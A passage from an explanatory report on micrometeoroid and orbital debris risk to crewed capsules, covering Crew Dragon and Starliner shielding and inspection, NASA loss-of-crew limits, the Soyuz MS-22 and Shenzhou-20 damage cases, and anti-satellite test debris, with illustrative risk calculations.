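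NASA acted faster on a related problem. The program's chief safety officer, who planned to apply the 1 in 200 limit, managed safety within the program's budget and schedule and was also responsible for independently reviewing that work. The officer would have had to endorse certification in both roles. After the loss of Columbia, investigators had recommended keeping such reviews independent of the program. In July 2018, the month GAO published its audit, NASA approved a policy separating the two roles.

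GAO also recommended that NASA document what it had learned from using loss-of-crew probability as a safety threshold, so that later programs could benefit. NASA agreed and expected to finish by the end of May 2019. As of August 2025 it had not done so, and officials told GAO that they would wait until after Boeing's certification review. Problems on Starliner's crewed test flight in 2024 had delayed that review, which NASA then planned to hold in the first quarter of 2026.

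## Crew Dragon and Starliner: shielding, inspection and acceptance

Boeing and SpaceX both strengthened their capsules against debris before NASA recorded that the capsules met their loss-of-crew requirements. *NASA WG3 MMOD Protection Summary* (Christiansen, Hyde and Miller, 2019), presented to an international committee on space debris, reports that NASA's impact specialists had finished testing both vehicles and checking them against the debris requirements. It calls the changes to both vehicles "significant".

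### What changed on the capsules

Their summary does not list the strengthened surfaces or give the reduction in calculated risk. Colloredo's mention of sturdier thermal protection suggests that at least some of the new material went onto the parts that must survive re-entry. NASA engineers considered those parts a major weakness of the station's return vehicles.

Each vehicle's layout also suggests where it is most vulnerable. On Soyuz, the main heat shield is thick and has another module behind it, while the thermal protection on the capsule's sides is thinner and takes more impacts. Orion had the same pattern, with 86% of its debris risk in the backshell. Starliner also has a service module behind its heat shield, so its sides are probably its weak point too. Crew Dragon is different because the "trunk" behind its heat shield is a hollow cylinder. The trunk's walls protect the heat shield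 from particles arriving from the side, but particles can still enter through the open end.

Engineers redesigning a vehicle can also use impact tests to compare shields and to measure how much damage a part can take before it fails, as Christiansen, Lear and Hyde explain in *Hypervelocity Impact Testing and MMOD Risk Reduction*. Such tests can lower the calculated risk without any change to the vehicle, as they did for Orion's propellant tanks.

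The published estimates show an improvement but not its size. In 2017 both capsules fell somewhat short of their targets, and by March 2020 NASA had documented that both met their contracts. Some of that change may have come from how NASA did the calculation.

A fairly small improvement in a shield could have made a large difference. If the number of particles falls with the 3.2 power of their diameter, as it did on average in the benchmark calculation with ORDEM 3.0, a shield that stops particles 19% wider will have 43% fewer critical impacts. Under the Whipple equation, stopping those wider particles would require a rear wall about 30% thicker. For the illustrative capsule with 20 m² of critical surface and a 3.2 mm wall, the extra aluminium would weigh about 50 kg.

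Kathy Lueders, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, argued that adding shielding can reduce overall safety. Mosher (2020), in *NASA calculated how risky SpaceX's first launch of humans could be*, quotes her as saying that tons of shielding might require an extra booster, which would bring its own risk. Her argument is good against tons of shielding but much weaker against 50 kg. However, heat-shield tiles do not behave like Whipple shields, so the mass needed could be quite different. The companies would also have had to retest a thicker heat shield, which takes time and money.

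Despite the added protection, the safety panel still named parachutes and debris damage while docked as the two main risks for both capsules shortly before the first test flights, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Urges Vigilance as U.S. Resumes Human Space Launches*.

### Inspecting a docked capsule

NASA's other way to reduce the debris risk was to look for damage before the crew left the station. It planned such an inspection for Demo-2, Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, which took Bob Behnken and Doug Hurley to the station in May 2020.

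Controllers on the ground can operate television cameras on the outside of the station, and astronauts can take photographs through its windows, but these views leave many blind spots. Visiting Shuttles also photographed the station from a distance until 2011. NASA therefore planned to survey Crew Dragon with cameras on the station's robotic arm, which controllers can move to get a better angle.

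Because the trunk is hollow, the cameras could still see part of the heat shield. A NASA spokesperson said in Business Insider's *Before 2 astronauts can return to Earth via SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule* that an impact mark on the trunk could also serve as a warning. If the survey found one, NASA could order further inspection.

Starliner's service module blocks the cameras' view of its heat shield much more completely. But a structure that blocks the view also blocks most particles, so the share of dangerous damage visible to the cameras may be larger than the visible share of the surface.

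Specialists then have to distinguish any impact mark in the images from scratches or stains that were there at launch, measure it, and compare it with damage from impact tests. The size of the marks helps, since Hyde and colleagues' tests on the insulation of the older cargo Dragon suggest that a 1 mm particle would leave a mark about 1 cm wide. That figure is an extrapolation, because the particles in their inspections were all smaller than half a millimetre. In February 2019, NASA's specialists identified larger damage from photographs, a 5 cm hole in one of the station's radiator panels.

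The depth of a mark is harder to judge from a photograph than its width, so specialists might see the mark clearly but still be unsure whether the remaining material could survive re-entry. They would then have to rely on test data, images from other angles, or a calculation of how the damaged area would heat up.

After the capsule undocked, SpaceX was responsible for making sure it could return safely, which included reviewing images and running analyses. But any serious doubt was much easier to act on before undocking, because the crew's best alternative was to stay on the station. The spokesperson told Business Insider that the station could support the two astronauts indefinitely while NASA and its partners looked for another spacecraft to bring them home.

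An inspection just before departure does not help in every emergency, because the capsule is also the crew's lifeboat and a fire or an air leak might force them to leave suddenly. If a particle damaged the heat shield in the second month and nobody inspected it until the sixth, the crew would have relied for four months on a lifeboat that might not survive reentry. Regular inspections would reduce this risk, but they take up time on the robotic arm.

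### Spacewalks and docking ports

An astronaut can inspect a suspicious mark more closely than a camera can, but a spacewalk is itself dangerous. Susan Helms, the chair of the safety panel, said at a panel meeting in June 2026 that spacesuit equipment more than 40 years old was making spacewalks increasingly challenging, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*.

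Suppose that a capsule has a debris risk of 0.30% per mission and that camera surveys remove 43% of it. If a spacewalk could remove half of what is left, it would prevent about 1 crew loss in 1,170 missions. A routine spacewalk would be worthwhile only if its own chance of killing someone were lower than that. But if cameras have found a mark and specialists think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the damage would be fatal, even a spacewalk with a 1 in 500 risk could easily be justified. So spacewalks make more sense for following up a survey than for replacing it.

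NASA can also change the exposure by choosing where a capsule docks. Commercial capsules can use a port at the front of the station's Harmony module or one on top of it. At the front port, the capsule's rear faces the direction of travel, which turns the open end of Crew Dragon's trunk towards much of the oncoming debris. At the top port, the rear points away from the Earth and one side of the capsule faces forward. Hyde and colleagues had to account for port and orientation when they worked out which side of a returned cargo Dragon had been more exposed.

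Neither port is safer for every capsule. The front port could suit a capsule with a well-covered heat shield and thin sides, while the top port might suit one with thicker sides and a less well-covered heat shield. The station also shelters each port differently, and NASA has to keep a port free for the next arrival.

### How much an inspection is worth

Inspecting a docked capsule depends on much the same conditions as the Shuttle's late inspection. The share of the debris risk that an inspection removes is

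C = v · p · s,

where v is the share of critical damage that the cameras can see, p is the chance that specialists recognise visible damage as dangerous, and s is the chance of a safe alternative return. Each factor applies to the cases left by the one before it.

If debris accounts for a share f of the total risk R, the total after inspection is

R′ = R(1 − f · C).

Reducing the loss-of-crew risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 270 means removing 26% of it. Debris's share of the total risk (f) multiplied by the fraction of debris risk that inspection removes (C) must therefore be 0.26. NASA has not given debris's share for either capsule, so the shares used here are illustrative. If debris were 60% of the total risk, inspection would have to remove about 43% of the debris risk. If the share were 40%, inspection would have to remove 65%. If it were less than 26%, even a perfect inspection would not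 be enough.

The table below applies the formula to a capsule with a total risk of 1 in 200, with debris accounting for 60% of that risk. The first three rows use a 97% chance of a safe alternative return, from the low end of the range NASA assumes for a rescue in its rules. All the other inputs are invented.

| Critical damage visible | Visible damage recognised | Safe alternative return | Debris risk removed | Total risk |
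|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 79% | 1 in 378 |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | 48% | 1 in 280 |
| 50% | 80% | 97% | 39% | 1 in 261 |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 41% | 1 in 264 |

The required 43% is achievable, but one weak factor can be enough to miss it. In the last row, the survey is excellent, but the result still falls short because half of the crews who avoid a damaged capsule do not get home safely by another route.

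The formula leaves out impacts after the survey. If NASA takes the images a week before the end of a 210-day mission, the survey misses about 3% of the damage. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A crew who stay behind because of harmless damage give up a safe ride and may have no lifeboat until another spacecraft arrives.

Of the three factors, NASA could most directly measure the chance of recognising dangerous damage. It could put impact damage of known size on a full-scale panel, photograph it with the cameras used for inspection in similar light, and count how often specialists judge it correctly. Without such a test, an inspection credit depends heavily on expert judgement.

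### Why a shorter stay can be misleading

Shorter stays reduce each mission's debris risk, but they require more launches and re-entries because NASA keeps the station occupied all year.

The illustrative capsule has a debris risk of 0.30% over 210 days and a risk of 0.20% from everything else, which does not depend on the length of the stay. If one such capsule is always at the station, the risks are:

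| Length of stay | Risk per mission | Missions per year | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 days | 1 in 270 | 3.1 | 1 in 88 |
| 210 days | 1 in 200 | 1.7 | 1 in 115 |
| 210 days, with inspections removing 43% of debris risk | 1 in 270 | 1.7 | 1 in 155 |
| 235 days | 1 in 187 | 1.6 | 1 in 120 |

Cutting the stay to 119 days would meet the per-mission limit of 1 in 270 but raise the chance of losing a crew in any given year by about 31%, because there would be more launches and landings each year and just as many dangerous impacts. Inspections meet the same limit and also reduce the annual risk.

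A per-mission limit can therefore encourage shorter missions, which reduce the risk to an individual astronaut but, under these assumptions, increase the risk to the station program as a whole. The program's risk might not increase if the crew's time in orbit or the capsule's age creates other risks that grow quickly with the length of the stay.

### The 1 in 276 estimate

Just before Demo-2, NASA told Mosher that the flight had a 1 in 276 chance of killing the crew and a 1 in 60 chance of failing without killing them. The requirements were 1 in 270 and 1 in 55, so Crew Dragon met both. The 1 in 276 figure included the benefit of measures such as inspecting the docked capsule for debris damage.

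Good inspection turns some potential crew losses into mission losses, as in the analysis of Orion's station missions. Mosher attributes part of the gap between the two figures to the escape system, which can carry the crew away from a failing rocket. Mosher also mentions the extra shielding and the photographs taken before departure.

The margin over the requirement was only about 2%, much smaller than the uncertainty. According to NASASpaceflight, a member of the safety panel gave an example in 2017 in which a calculated risk of 1 in 300 could be anywhere from 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200.

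The small margin also means that the pass almost certainly depended on inspections. If inspections removed more than about 2.2% of the total risk, that risk would have been above 1 in 270 without them. With debris at 60% of the total, inspections would have had to catch only one dangerous impact in 27 to remove that much.

This helps to identify which limit NASA applied. In 2018 the contracting officer said that SpaceX had to meet 1 in 270 without counting inspections. If that requirement still applied in March 2020, when NASA documented that Crew Dragon met its contract, inspections could have contributed almost nothing to the later figure of 1 in 276. NASA more likely applied limits of 1 in 200 for the capsule alone and 1 in 270 with inspections. In that case, if the other inputs were the same, inspections removed between 2% and 28% of the total risk.

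Mosher gives the planned stay as up to 110 days but does not specify whether the 1 in 276 figure was for that period or for the standard 210 days. The online encyclopedia entry *Crew Dragon Endeavour* puts the shorter limit at 119 days and attributes it to that capsule's solar panels. The astronauts came home after about nine weeks.

If the figure was for 110 days, it is of little use for judging the risk of a normal mission. The illustrative capsule's risk of 1 in 200 over 210 days would fall to 1 in 280 over 110 days, even without inspection. Conversely, if debris made up 60% of a 1 in 276 risk over 110 days, extending the flight to 210 days would raise the risk to about 1 in 179.

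NASA declared that Demo-2 met the 1 in 270 target with inspections counted. The capsule's design alone had not met that target for a 210-day mission. Debris did not make the target impossible, since NASA's final assessments met it even though the 2017 estimates had missed it.

### Certification and risk acceptance

NASA gave Crew Dragon an interim human-rating certification for the Demo-2 test flight and full certification later in 2020. Associate Administrator Stephen Jurczyk chaired the test flight's readiness review in May. Under the procedure GAO describes, the program then had to recommend full certification to a separate agency review, which the head of NASA's human exploration directorate would chair.

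Jurczyk said publicly that NASA was ready to accept a remaining risk on Demo-2. That risk concerned the launch escape system, not debris. In April 2019 a Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test of the system's engines. A slug of oxidiser had shot into a titanium valve under high pressure and set it on fire. SpaceX changed the design and tested the system again on the ground and in flight.

The review also covered the parachutes at length. An earlier version had failed in a 2019 test, and engineers found that the load could spread unevenly between parts of the parachute in ways their models had not predicted. SpaceX switched to a stronger design and tested it 27 times. According to SpaceNews, Jurczyk told reporters that this was fewer tests than usual for qualifying a parachute, but that NASA had very high confidence in the new design.

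Debris risk would have needed a similar formal decision if the capsule had missed its limit. NASA documented that SpaceX met the contract requirement, so it did not need the loss-of-crew waiver that McErlean had expected in 2017. Whoever certified the capsule still accepted all the debris risk that remained below the limit, and the assumption that inspections would work.

The total for a normal 210-day mission is less clear. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 summary by NASA's inspector general, says Crew Dragon was certified in 2020 but gives no loss-of-crew figure for it or for Starliner. GAO's account of the contract assessments gives none for Starliner either, so the two capsules can't be ranked by debris risk.

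### Longer Dragon missions

SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions under the program by June 2026, according to NASA OIG, and some of its crews have stayed in orbit longer than the 210 days in the requirement. Crew-8 launched in March 2024 for a mission of about 180 days. Two hurricanes and other bad weather delayed its departure from the station until 23 October, Spaceflight Now reported, so the capsule spent nearly eight months in orbit.

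NASA also considered planning longer missions from the start. In August 2025 it was thinking about extending Crew-11's stay to eight months, partly for budget reasons, according to the National Space Society's *Crew 11 docking*. The crew instead came home for medical reasons after 167 days, the duration in NASA's account of the return. But the crew that left in October 2026 was due to have spent 235 days in orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX's Crew 13 docks with space station*.

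A 235-day stay involves 12% more debris exposure than a 210-day stay. If the illustrative capsule just met the 1 in 270 limit with inspections over 210 days, its risk over 235 days would be 1 in 256. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but it puts the capsule over the limit. The 30-day allowance for a late replacement crew would already have been used up.

The longer flights may still have been justified, because fewer launches and landings may offset the additional exposure, as they do in the annual figures above. But a calculation for 210 days does not cover a longer mission, so NASA needs either a new estimate or a recorded risk acceptance before it plans one.

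By 2026 NASA was moving back towards shorter stays. In a May procurement notice, it cited "recently shortened ISS mission durations" as one reason to buy six more SpaceX missions, Spaceflight Now reported. It moved Crew-13's launch up from November to September to make crew rotations more frequent, and planned for that crew to stay about six months. The change will reduce each capsule's exposure to debris, although that was not NASA's public reason for it.

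### Starliner and the risk ranking

Starliner's first crewed flight, launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on board, came close to disaster for reasons unrelated to debris. As it approached the station, five of the small thrusters on its service module failed, and the spacecraft temporarily could not fully control its position and orientation. Controllers and the crew recovered four of the five, which allowed the capsule to dock, according to the investigation findings that SpaceQ reproduces.

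The most likely cause was a combination of problems: some of the oxidiser vaporised before it reached the thrusters, Teflon seals swelled and restricted the flow through the valves, and the guidance system fired the thrusters heavily. Helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters, also leaked from seven of the eight manifolds that distribute it.

NASA kept the astronauts on the station and brought Starliner back empty in September. During the descent, a thruster on the crew module also failed, which left the system with no tolerance for another failure. Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. Their return provides some evidence for one part of the inspection credit, that astronauts with a doubtful capsule could stay on the station and find another way home, although it took nine months.

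In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA said that nobody was hurt but that there had been potential for a significant mishap. NASASpaceflight reported that the event should have qualified much earlier, because its cost was one hundred times the threshold for that category. NASA took 21 months to apply that threshold.

NASA's ranking of debris as the largest risk was for missions of up to 210 days. On the 14-day test flight that NASA originally had in mind, the illustrative capsule's debris risk would be 0.02%, compared with 0.20% for everything else, so debris would make up 9% of the total instead of 60%. A thruster problem on a short test flight therefore doesn't contradict that ranking.

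Starliner's loss of control near the station on its first crewed flight is hard to reconcile with a total loss-of-crew risk of around 1 in 270. If such a failure had a 1 in 10 chance of killing the crew, it should have happened on no more than 1 flight in 50, even if it accounted for all of the capsule's 0.20% non-debris risk. Starliner had also lost ten thrusters on its first uncrewed flight in 2019 and three on its second in 2022. The 1 in 10 is a guess, but given that history, the propulsion system was probably much more dangerous than the total allows.

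The investigation gives a plausible reason for such an error. Boeing had allowed the propulsion system to operate outside the limits it was qualified for, and NASA had approved variances from its requirements. Inquiries into the earlier failures often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as unexplained. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman concluded that the gaps in qualification made Starliner "less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles", according to NASASpaceflight. A probabilistic risk assessment can include thruster failures, but it will underestimate them if analysts assume the thrusters operate within their tested limits.

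Crew Dragon's 2019 explosion during development was a similar surprise, and it also began in the propulsion system, with a valve fire. The parachute problems were less surprising because the safety panel had already put parachutes near the top of its list. The ranking therefore drew attention to one real weakness but gave little warning of the explosion or the scale of Starliner's thruster failures.

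Debris can be the largest known risk while a larger one remains undetected, as happened with Starliner's thrusters. Crew Dragon's safe record does not establish how large its debris risk is. If that risk were 60% of 1 in 270 per mission, Crew Dragon would still have a 97% chance of completing 12 missions without losing a crew to debris.

Starliner's urgent work is now on other systems. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, quotes the inspector general's report as naming helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute anomalies as the problems that have prevented certification. The leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026, and the inspector general considered certification unlikely before 2027.

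Boeing has since modified the service module to reduce overheating around the thrusters, and also plans to change the thruster valve design. NASA will test the first of these changes on Starliner-1, an uncrewed cargo flight. In September, NASA expected to launch Starliner-1 in December 2026 or January 2027 and to fly a crew on Starliner-2 in 2028 (Xinhua, *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner*, 2026). By late October, the capsule was fully assembled and the launch was scheduled for January (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026).

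## Soyuz MS-22 and Shenzhou-20: damaged return craft

Micrometeoroids or debris probably kept two crews from returning in their own capsules, as faulty thrusters did with Starliner's crew in 2024. In December 2022, the Soyuz MS-22 capsule lost its coolant while docked at the International Space Station. In November 2025, astronauts on China's Tiangong station found cracks in a window of their Shenzhou-20 capsule. Officials judged both capsules unfit to carry their crews, who returned safely in other capsules.

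### The leak on Soyuz MS-22

Soyuz MS-22 took Sergey Prokopyev, Dmitri Petelin and Frank Rubio to the International Space Station on 21 September 2022 for a six-month mission. On 15 December, coolant began to spray from the spacecraft's service module as Prokopyev and Petelin prepared for a spacewalk, which controllers cancelled. The cooling system removes heat from the crew and the electronics, so without it the cabin could have become dangerously hot during the return to Earth.

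Controllers inspected the outside of the Soyuz with cameras on the station's robotic arms and found a small hole. In January 2023 Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, announced that the hole was less than a millimetre wide and that a micrometeoroid had made it. Nobody could check this in a laboratory, because a Soyuz drops its service module before re-entry and the module burns up.

The station's partners planned for crews to shelter in their return craft but had no rules for what to do if that craft had failed, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). NASA and SpaceX studied how many extra people could ride in the Crew Dragon then at the station, and settled on one. That fifth person would have had no helmet, no life-support connection and poorer restraints than the other four, and so a greater risk of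 injury if the cabin lost pressure.

In mid-January the crew moved Rubio's seat liner into the Dragon. Prokopyev and Petelin would still have had to use the damaged Soyuz in an emergency, but its cabin would have heated up more slowly with two people instead of three.

Roscosmos had no spare capsule ready to launch, so it took the one it was preparing for the next crew, Soyuz MS-23, and launched it empty on 24 February 2023. The new capsule docked 73 days after the leak began, and MS-22 landed safely without a crew in March. Because the next crew had lost its capsule, the three men also flew that crew's mission. They landed on 27 September after 371 days, the longest single spaceflight by an American.

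### A second leak

On 11 February 2023, before MS-23 had launched, a Progress cargo ship at the station also lost its coolant. Soyuz and Progress have similar cooling systems, so a manufacturing defect became a serious possibility. Roscosmos delayed MS-23 for further checks, then attributed the second leak to an external impact as well.

The timing of the second leak alone is fairly strong evidence for a defect. If impacts puncture a cooling system on a Russian ship at the station about once every 20 years, the chance of another puncture within 58 days is about 1 in 126. If a shared defect had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a second leak in that time, the second leak would be about 13 times as likely with a defect as without one. Someone who thought a defect was 10% likely after the first leak should have raised that estimate to 58% after the second.

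Those inputs are guesses, and radiators are large, thin-walled targets, so punctures may be more common than that. A clear image of an impact hole would also be stronger evidence than the coincidence. But in October 2023 a third Russian radiator leaked, on the station's Nauka module, which makes the leaks harder to attribute to chance.

NASA's *Significant Incidents and Close Calls in Human Spaceflight* (2024), a chart by its flight safety office, lists both the Soyuz and the Progress leaks as MMOD damage without qualification. A few months later, the NASA Office of Inspector General called the strike on the Soyuz "probable", which fits the public evidence better.

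### Cracks in Shenzhou-20's window

Shenzhou-20 had spent more than six months in orbit when its commander, Chen Dong, made final checks of the return capsule on 4 November 2025, a day before the planned landing. He saw a triangular mark on the window and thought for a moment that a leaf had stuck to the outside. The crew photographed it with a tablet and a phone, then examined it with a 40-power microscope normally used to check spacesuit seals. Chen said in an interview that some of the cracks went through the glass (David, *Some of the cracks had penetrated through*).

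Only the outermost of the window's three panes was cracked. Flight engineer Wang Jie said he was not especially worried, because the two inner panes hold the cabin's air. But 崔, 吴 and 陶 (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV, in *视频丨神二十舷窗裂纹如何维修?*, that the outer pane has to withstand more than 1,000°C during re-entry and that engineers judged a crack through it could endanger the crew.

NASA's engineers worried most about this kind of delayed danger to docked capsules. The crew found the crack because it was in a window. A crack of the same size in the insulation on the capsule's side would have been invisible from inside, and the crew would probably have left the next day as planned.

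Reuters' *Shenzhou-20 to Return Uncrewed for Crack Study* (2025) gave the suspected object's size as about 1 mm across and described Shenzhou-20 as the first Chinese crewed spacecraft ruled unfit during its mission. Chen's crew returned to Earth on 14 November, nine days late, after 204 days in space. They travelled in Shenzhou-21, which had brought their replacements two weeks earlier.

### Eleven days without a sound capsule

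The swap left the three replacements, Zhang Lu, Wu Fei and Zhang Hongzhang, with only the cracked Shenzhou-20 and a cargo ship that could not carry people home. They held extra drills for fire, loss of pressure and medical emergencies. In an emergency, they planned to retreat to the Wentian laboratory module or another section they could seal off, Zhang Lu told CCTV in *面对面丨舷窗裂纹、极限出舱 他们直面考验书写中国航天新篇章* (央视新闻, 2026). He said they had to be careful in everything they did because they had no capsule to rely on.

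Before the swap, six astronauts shared three sound seats, and afterwards the three who remained had none. If everyone had to leave, three people would have had to ride in the damaged capsule whether or not the station had waited for a new capsule before sending anyone home. However, the swap meant that a single sick astronaut could no longer go home in a sound capsule.

China could end the gap quickly because it keeps a second rocket and capsule in reserve for each crewed launch. It launched Shenzhou-22 without a crew on 25 November, which the space agency counts as a 20-day response, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades Shenzhou XXIII spaceship porthole protection against space debris* (2026). When China first postponed the landing, Physics World's *China’s Shenzhou-20 crewed spacecraft return delayed by space debris impact* reported that the reserve could launch within eight days. The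 eight days probably run from the launch order to liftoff, whereas the 20 days also covered the diagnosis and the crew's return.

Shenzhou-22 also carried a device to reinforce the broken window. Engineers had ruled out an external patch because the outer surface has to be smooth for re-entry, so the astronauts fitted the device from inside the cabin. During a spacewalk on 9 December, Zhang Lu rode the robotic arm to the window and photographed it up close. He saw fine cracks around it that he had not seen from inside.

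The capsule landed empty on 19 January 2026 after 270 days in orbit. *Debris-hit spacecraft returns after 270 days in orbit* (Zhao, 2026) reported that a first inspection found the exterior intact and the cargo in good condition. Unlike the Soyuz radiator, the broken part came back, so laboratories could look for traces of metal or meteoroid in the cracks. Four months later the agency still described the impact as "suspected", and CCTV used the same word in September.

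Engineers changed the window design before they were certain of the cause. Astronauts need the window to judge whether they have landed somewhere safe, and to orient the capsule by eye if the automatic system fails, so it could not be removed. Engineers added a second heat-resistant pane and a further protective layer inside the cabin, according to 人民日报's *神舟二十三号飞船有多项创新* (2026). They had planned this for Shenzhou-24 but brought it forward to Shenzhou-23, 央视新闻 (2026) reported. That meant replacing the window when the spacecraft was already fully assembled and on standby at the launch site.

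The emergency launch also used up the reserve capsule. According to *在轨交接完成！神舟飞船这些年都有哪些变化？* (杨, 2026), China did not return to full standby, with one capsule in orbit and another ready on the ground, until Shenzhou-24 in November 2026, a year later.

### Finding the damage and replacing the capsule

| | Soyuz MS-22 | Shenzhou-20 |
|---|---|---|
| How the crew or controllers found out | Coolant sprayed into space | The commander saw a mark in final checks |
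| Warning before the planned return | About three months | One day |
| Best evidence of the cause | Images of a hole | Microscope and spacewalk images, and the returned window |
| Official cause | Micrometeoroid | Suspected debris |
| From discovery to a replacement at the station | 73 days | 21 days |
| Length of the crew's stay | 371 days | 204 days |

The Soyuz MS-22 leak was obvious and the Shenzhou-20 crack happened to be in view, so neither discovery came from a routine inspection of the outside. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that a camera survey would find a small hole in a heat shield, which NASA's inspection credit for Crew Dragon depends on.

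Soyuz MS-22 and Shenzhou-20 are better evidence that a crew can get home another way once someone has found the damage. Including Starliner's, three out of three crews have now done so. NASA's rules for the commercial capsules assume that a rescue works 97% to 99% of the time, and three successes are too few to confirm a rate that high. If only 80% of such rescues worked, three in a row would still succeed about half the time.

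The main danger in the meantime was a second emergency. If a crew has to abandon its station at short notice about once every 50 years, and leaving in the damaged capsule is certain to be fatal, the 73-day Soyuz gap would have carried a 1 in 250 risk of losing someone. That is slightly more than NASA allows a commercial capsule for a whole mission. Under the same assumptions, the risk over the 21 days on Tiangong would have been 1 in 870. Both damaged capsules later landed intact, so the real risks were probably lower.

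A reserve capsule looks very valuable to a crew whose return craft is damaged, but few crews are ever in that position. By November 2025, roughly 90 Soyuz, Crew Dragon and Shenzhou capsules had spent months docked at the two stations, and two had become unfit to carry a crew home after suspected impacts. On the same assumptions, cutting the time without a usable return craft from 73 days to 21 would save one crew in about 16,000 missions.

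That is a small return for keeping a rocket and capsule permanently ready, and it supports the NASA officials who told the agency's Office of Inspector General that the cost was prohibitive. China has more reason to keep a reserve, because its station depends on one type of crew capsule, while the International Space Station has two and expects a third. A reserve also spares a crew six extra months in space. Jan Osburg, an engineer at the RAND research institute, told David that the Chinese had shown good responsiveness and that the United States had not in the Starliner case. He thought SpaceX might have been able to send a Dragon within a few weeks, but nobody had discussed the details publicly.

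### Two events and the calculated risks

Two damaged capsules in about 90 missions is a rate of 1 in 45. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 12. If a manufacturing defect caused the Soyuz leak, only one event counts, and the interval widens to between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 16.

NASA has not published a comparable figure for Soyuz or Shenzhou. The nearest is the 2010 estimate for Orion, which put the risk of debris ending a seven-month station mission at 1 in 160. If that rate applied to all 90 capsules, the chance of at least one such event would be 43%, and of two or more about 11%. The two events are therefore weak evidence that the true rate for these older designs is higher than Orion's calculated rate, though they could also have occurred at Orion's rate.

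The loss-of-crew probability is even harder to test. No one has died from debris damage to a docked capsule, but 90 missions without a death only rule out a risk above about 1 in 30 per mission. The two damaged capsules' safe, empty landings add little evidence, because both would have landed safely 64% of the time even if each had a 1 in 5 chance of killing a crew. Shenzhou-20's window had also been reinforced, which made its landing a weaker test of the original damage.

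The size of the particle would be more informative, if anyone could establish it. The National Academies estimated in 1995 that about one particle between 1 mm and 1 cm would hit a 10-square-metre surface in ten years. At that rate, a window 25 cm across would have about a 1 in 3,800 chance of such a hit in the 194 days before Chen noticed the mark. For particles down to half a millimetre, the chance would be about 1 in 410. The first figure does not by itself show that the models badly underestimate millimetre-sized debris, because a capsule has many other vulnerable parts, and a hit on any of them would have looked just as unlikely afterwards.

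Both reported sizes are close to a millimetre, where the debris models are least certain. A confirmed measurement from Shenzhou-20's window would help reduce that uncertainty, though it would cover only one impact.

The two cases show that damage to parts other than the heat shield can make a capsule unfit to return its crew. An analysis that concentrates on thermal protection would miss a punctured radiator, and one that counts only deaths would give the puncture little weight if the crew could wait for another capsule.

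### Debris among the station's risks

NASA ranks debris as a top risk to the station's crew, structure, visiting capsules and continued operation, according to a September 2024 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General. Another top risk is an air leak that has persisted for years through cracks in a tunnel at the Russian end of the station. By August 2024, NASA had given the leak the highest possible risk score, five out of five for both likelihood and consequence. The audit gives no such score for debris.

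NASA has accepted part of the debris risk and does not intend to add more shielding to the station or its vehicles, because of the cost and technical difficulty. It concentrates on tracking objects so that the station can avoid them. The inspector general urged NASA to use commercial data on pieces between 5 and 10 cm, which the military network does not track. Using this data could prevent a catastrophic collision, but it would not have helped either damaged capsule, because the suspected particles were far smaller. On China's station, astronauts have been adding shields over exposed cables and pipes since the Shenzhou-18 mission, and Zhang Lu's crew fitted more on all three of their spacewalks.

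The inspector general also recommended that NASA write plans for reassigning seats if a Crew Dragon or Starliner is damaged, as it had already done for Soyuz. NASA agreed.

The air leak soon gave a practical reason for such plans. On 5 June 2026 Roscosmos prepared a more extensive repair after finding new leaks in the tunnel, and NASA ordered five people into the docked Crew Dragon as a precaution. Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026) reports that the capsule had only four seats. The fifth person, Chris Williams, was not part of its crew. The five had closed the hatch to the module where Dragon docks and set up the capsule's own radio link when Roscosmos decided only to take measurements that day. NASA cancelled the order the same morning.

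Debris did not cause the leak, but the order relied on the Dragon being undamaged. Even with a hole in its heat shield, the Dragon would have held air, so the five could have sheltered there safely. They would have been in danger if a failed repair had forced them to leave the station in it. A crew with a damaged capsule would normally wait on the station for another, but that morning the station itself might have become unsafe.

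## Reducing the debris itself

Capsule designers have to take the number of particles in orbit as given, but governments and satellite operators can together change the number that are man-made.

Meeting the 1 in 270 target without inspections would require a large reduction in man-made debris. Suppose that man-made debris causes two-thirds of the illustrative capsule's 0.30% risk from micrometeoroids and debris, and that everything else adds 0.20%, for a total of 1 in 200. The man-made flux would have to fall by about 65% to bring that total down to 1 in 270.

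### Two anti-satellite tests

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Confirms Russian ASAT Test Doubled Debris Risk to ISS* (2022) reports that the test made 3,537 pieces large enough to track, 2,809 of which were still in orbit 15 years later. The United States made 174 trackable pieces when it shot down a failing satellite in 2008. India made 130 when it destroyed a satellite in a 2019 test, and only 11 of those remained by January 2022. Fengyun-1C's debris has lasted longer mostly because the satellite was about 850 km up, where the air is extremely thin, while the American and Indian targets were much lower.

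In *China's Anti-Satellite Test*, a 2007 Space.com article, NASA debris scientist Nicholas Johnson said that the risk to the station from the test's debris had peaked soon after the break-up and that older debris again accounted for most of the risk. But fragments from the test are still coming down, and NASA reported that the station had to move to avoid one on 10 November 2021.

Five days later Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet spy satellite that weighed 1,750 kg and orbited less than 100 km above the station. The seven people on board, two of them Russian, closed hatches and sheltered in their capsules. By the following July, the US military had sent 560 warnings of fragments approaching the station, SpaceNews reported. NASA began planning a manoeuvre for 15 of them and carried out one.

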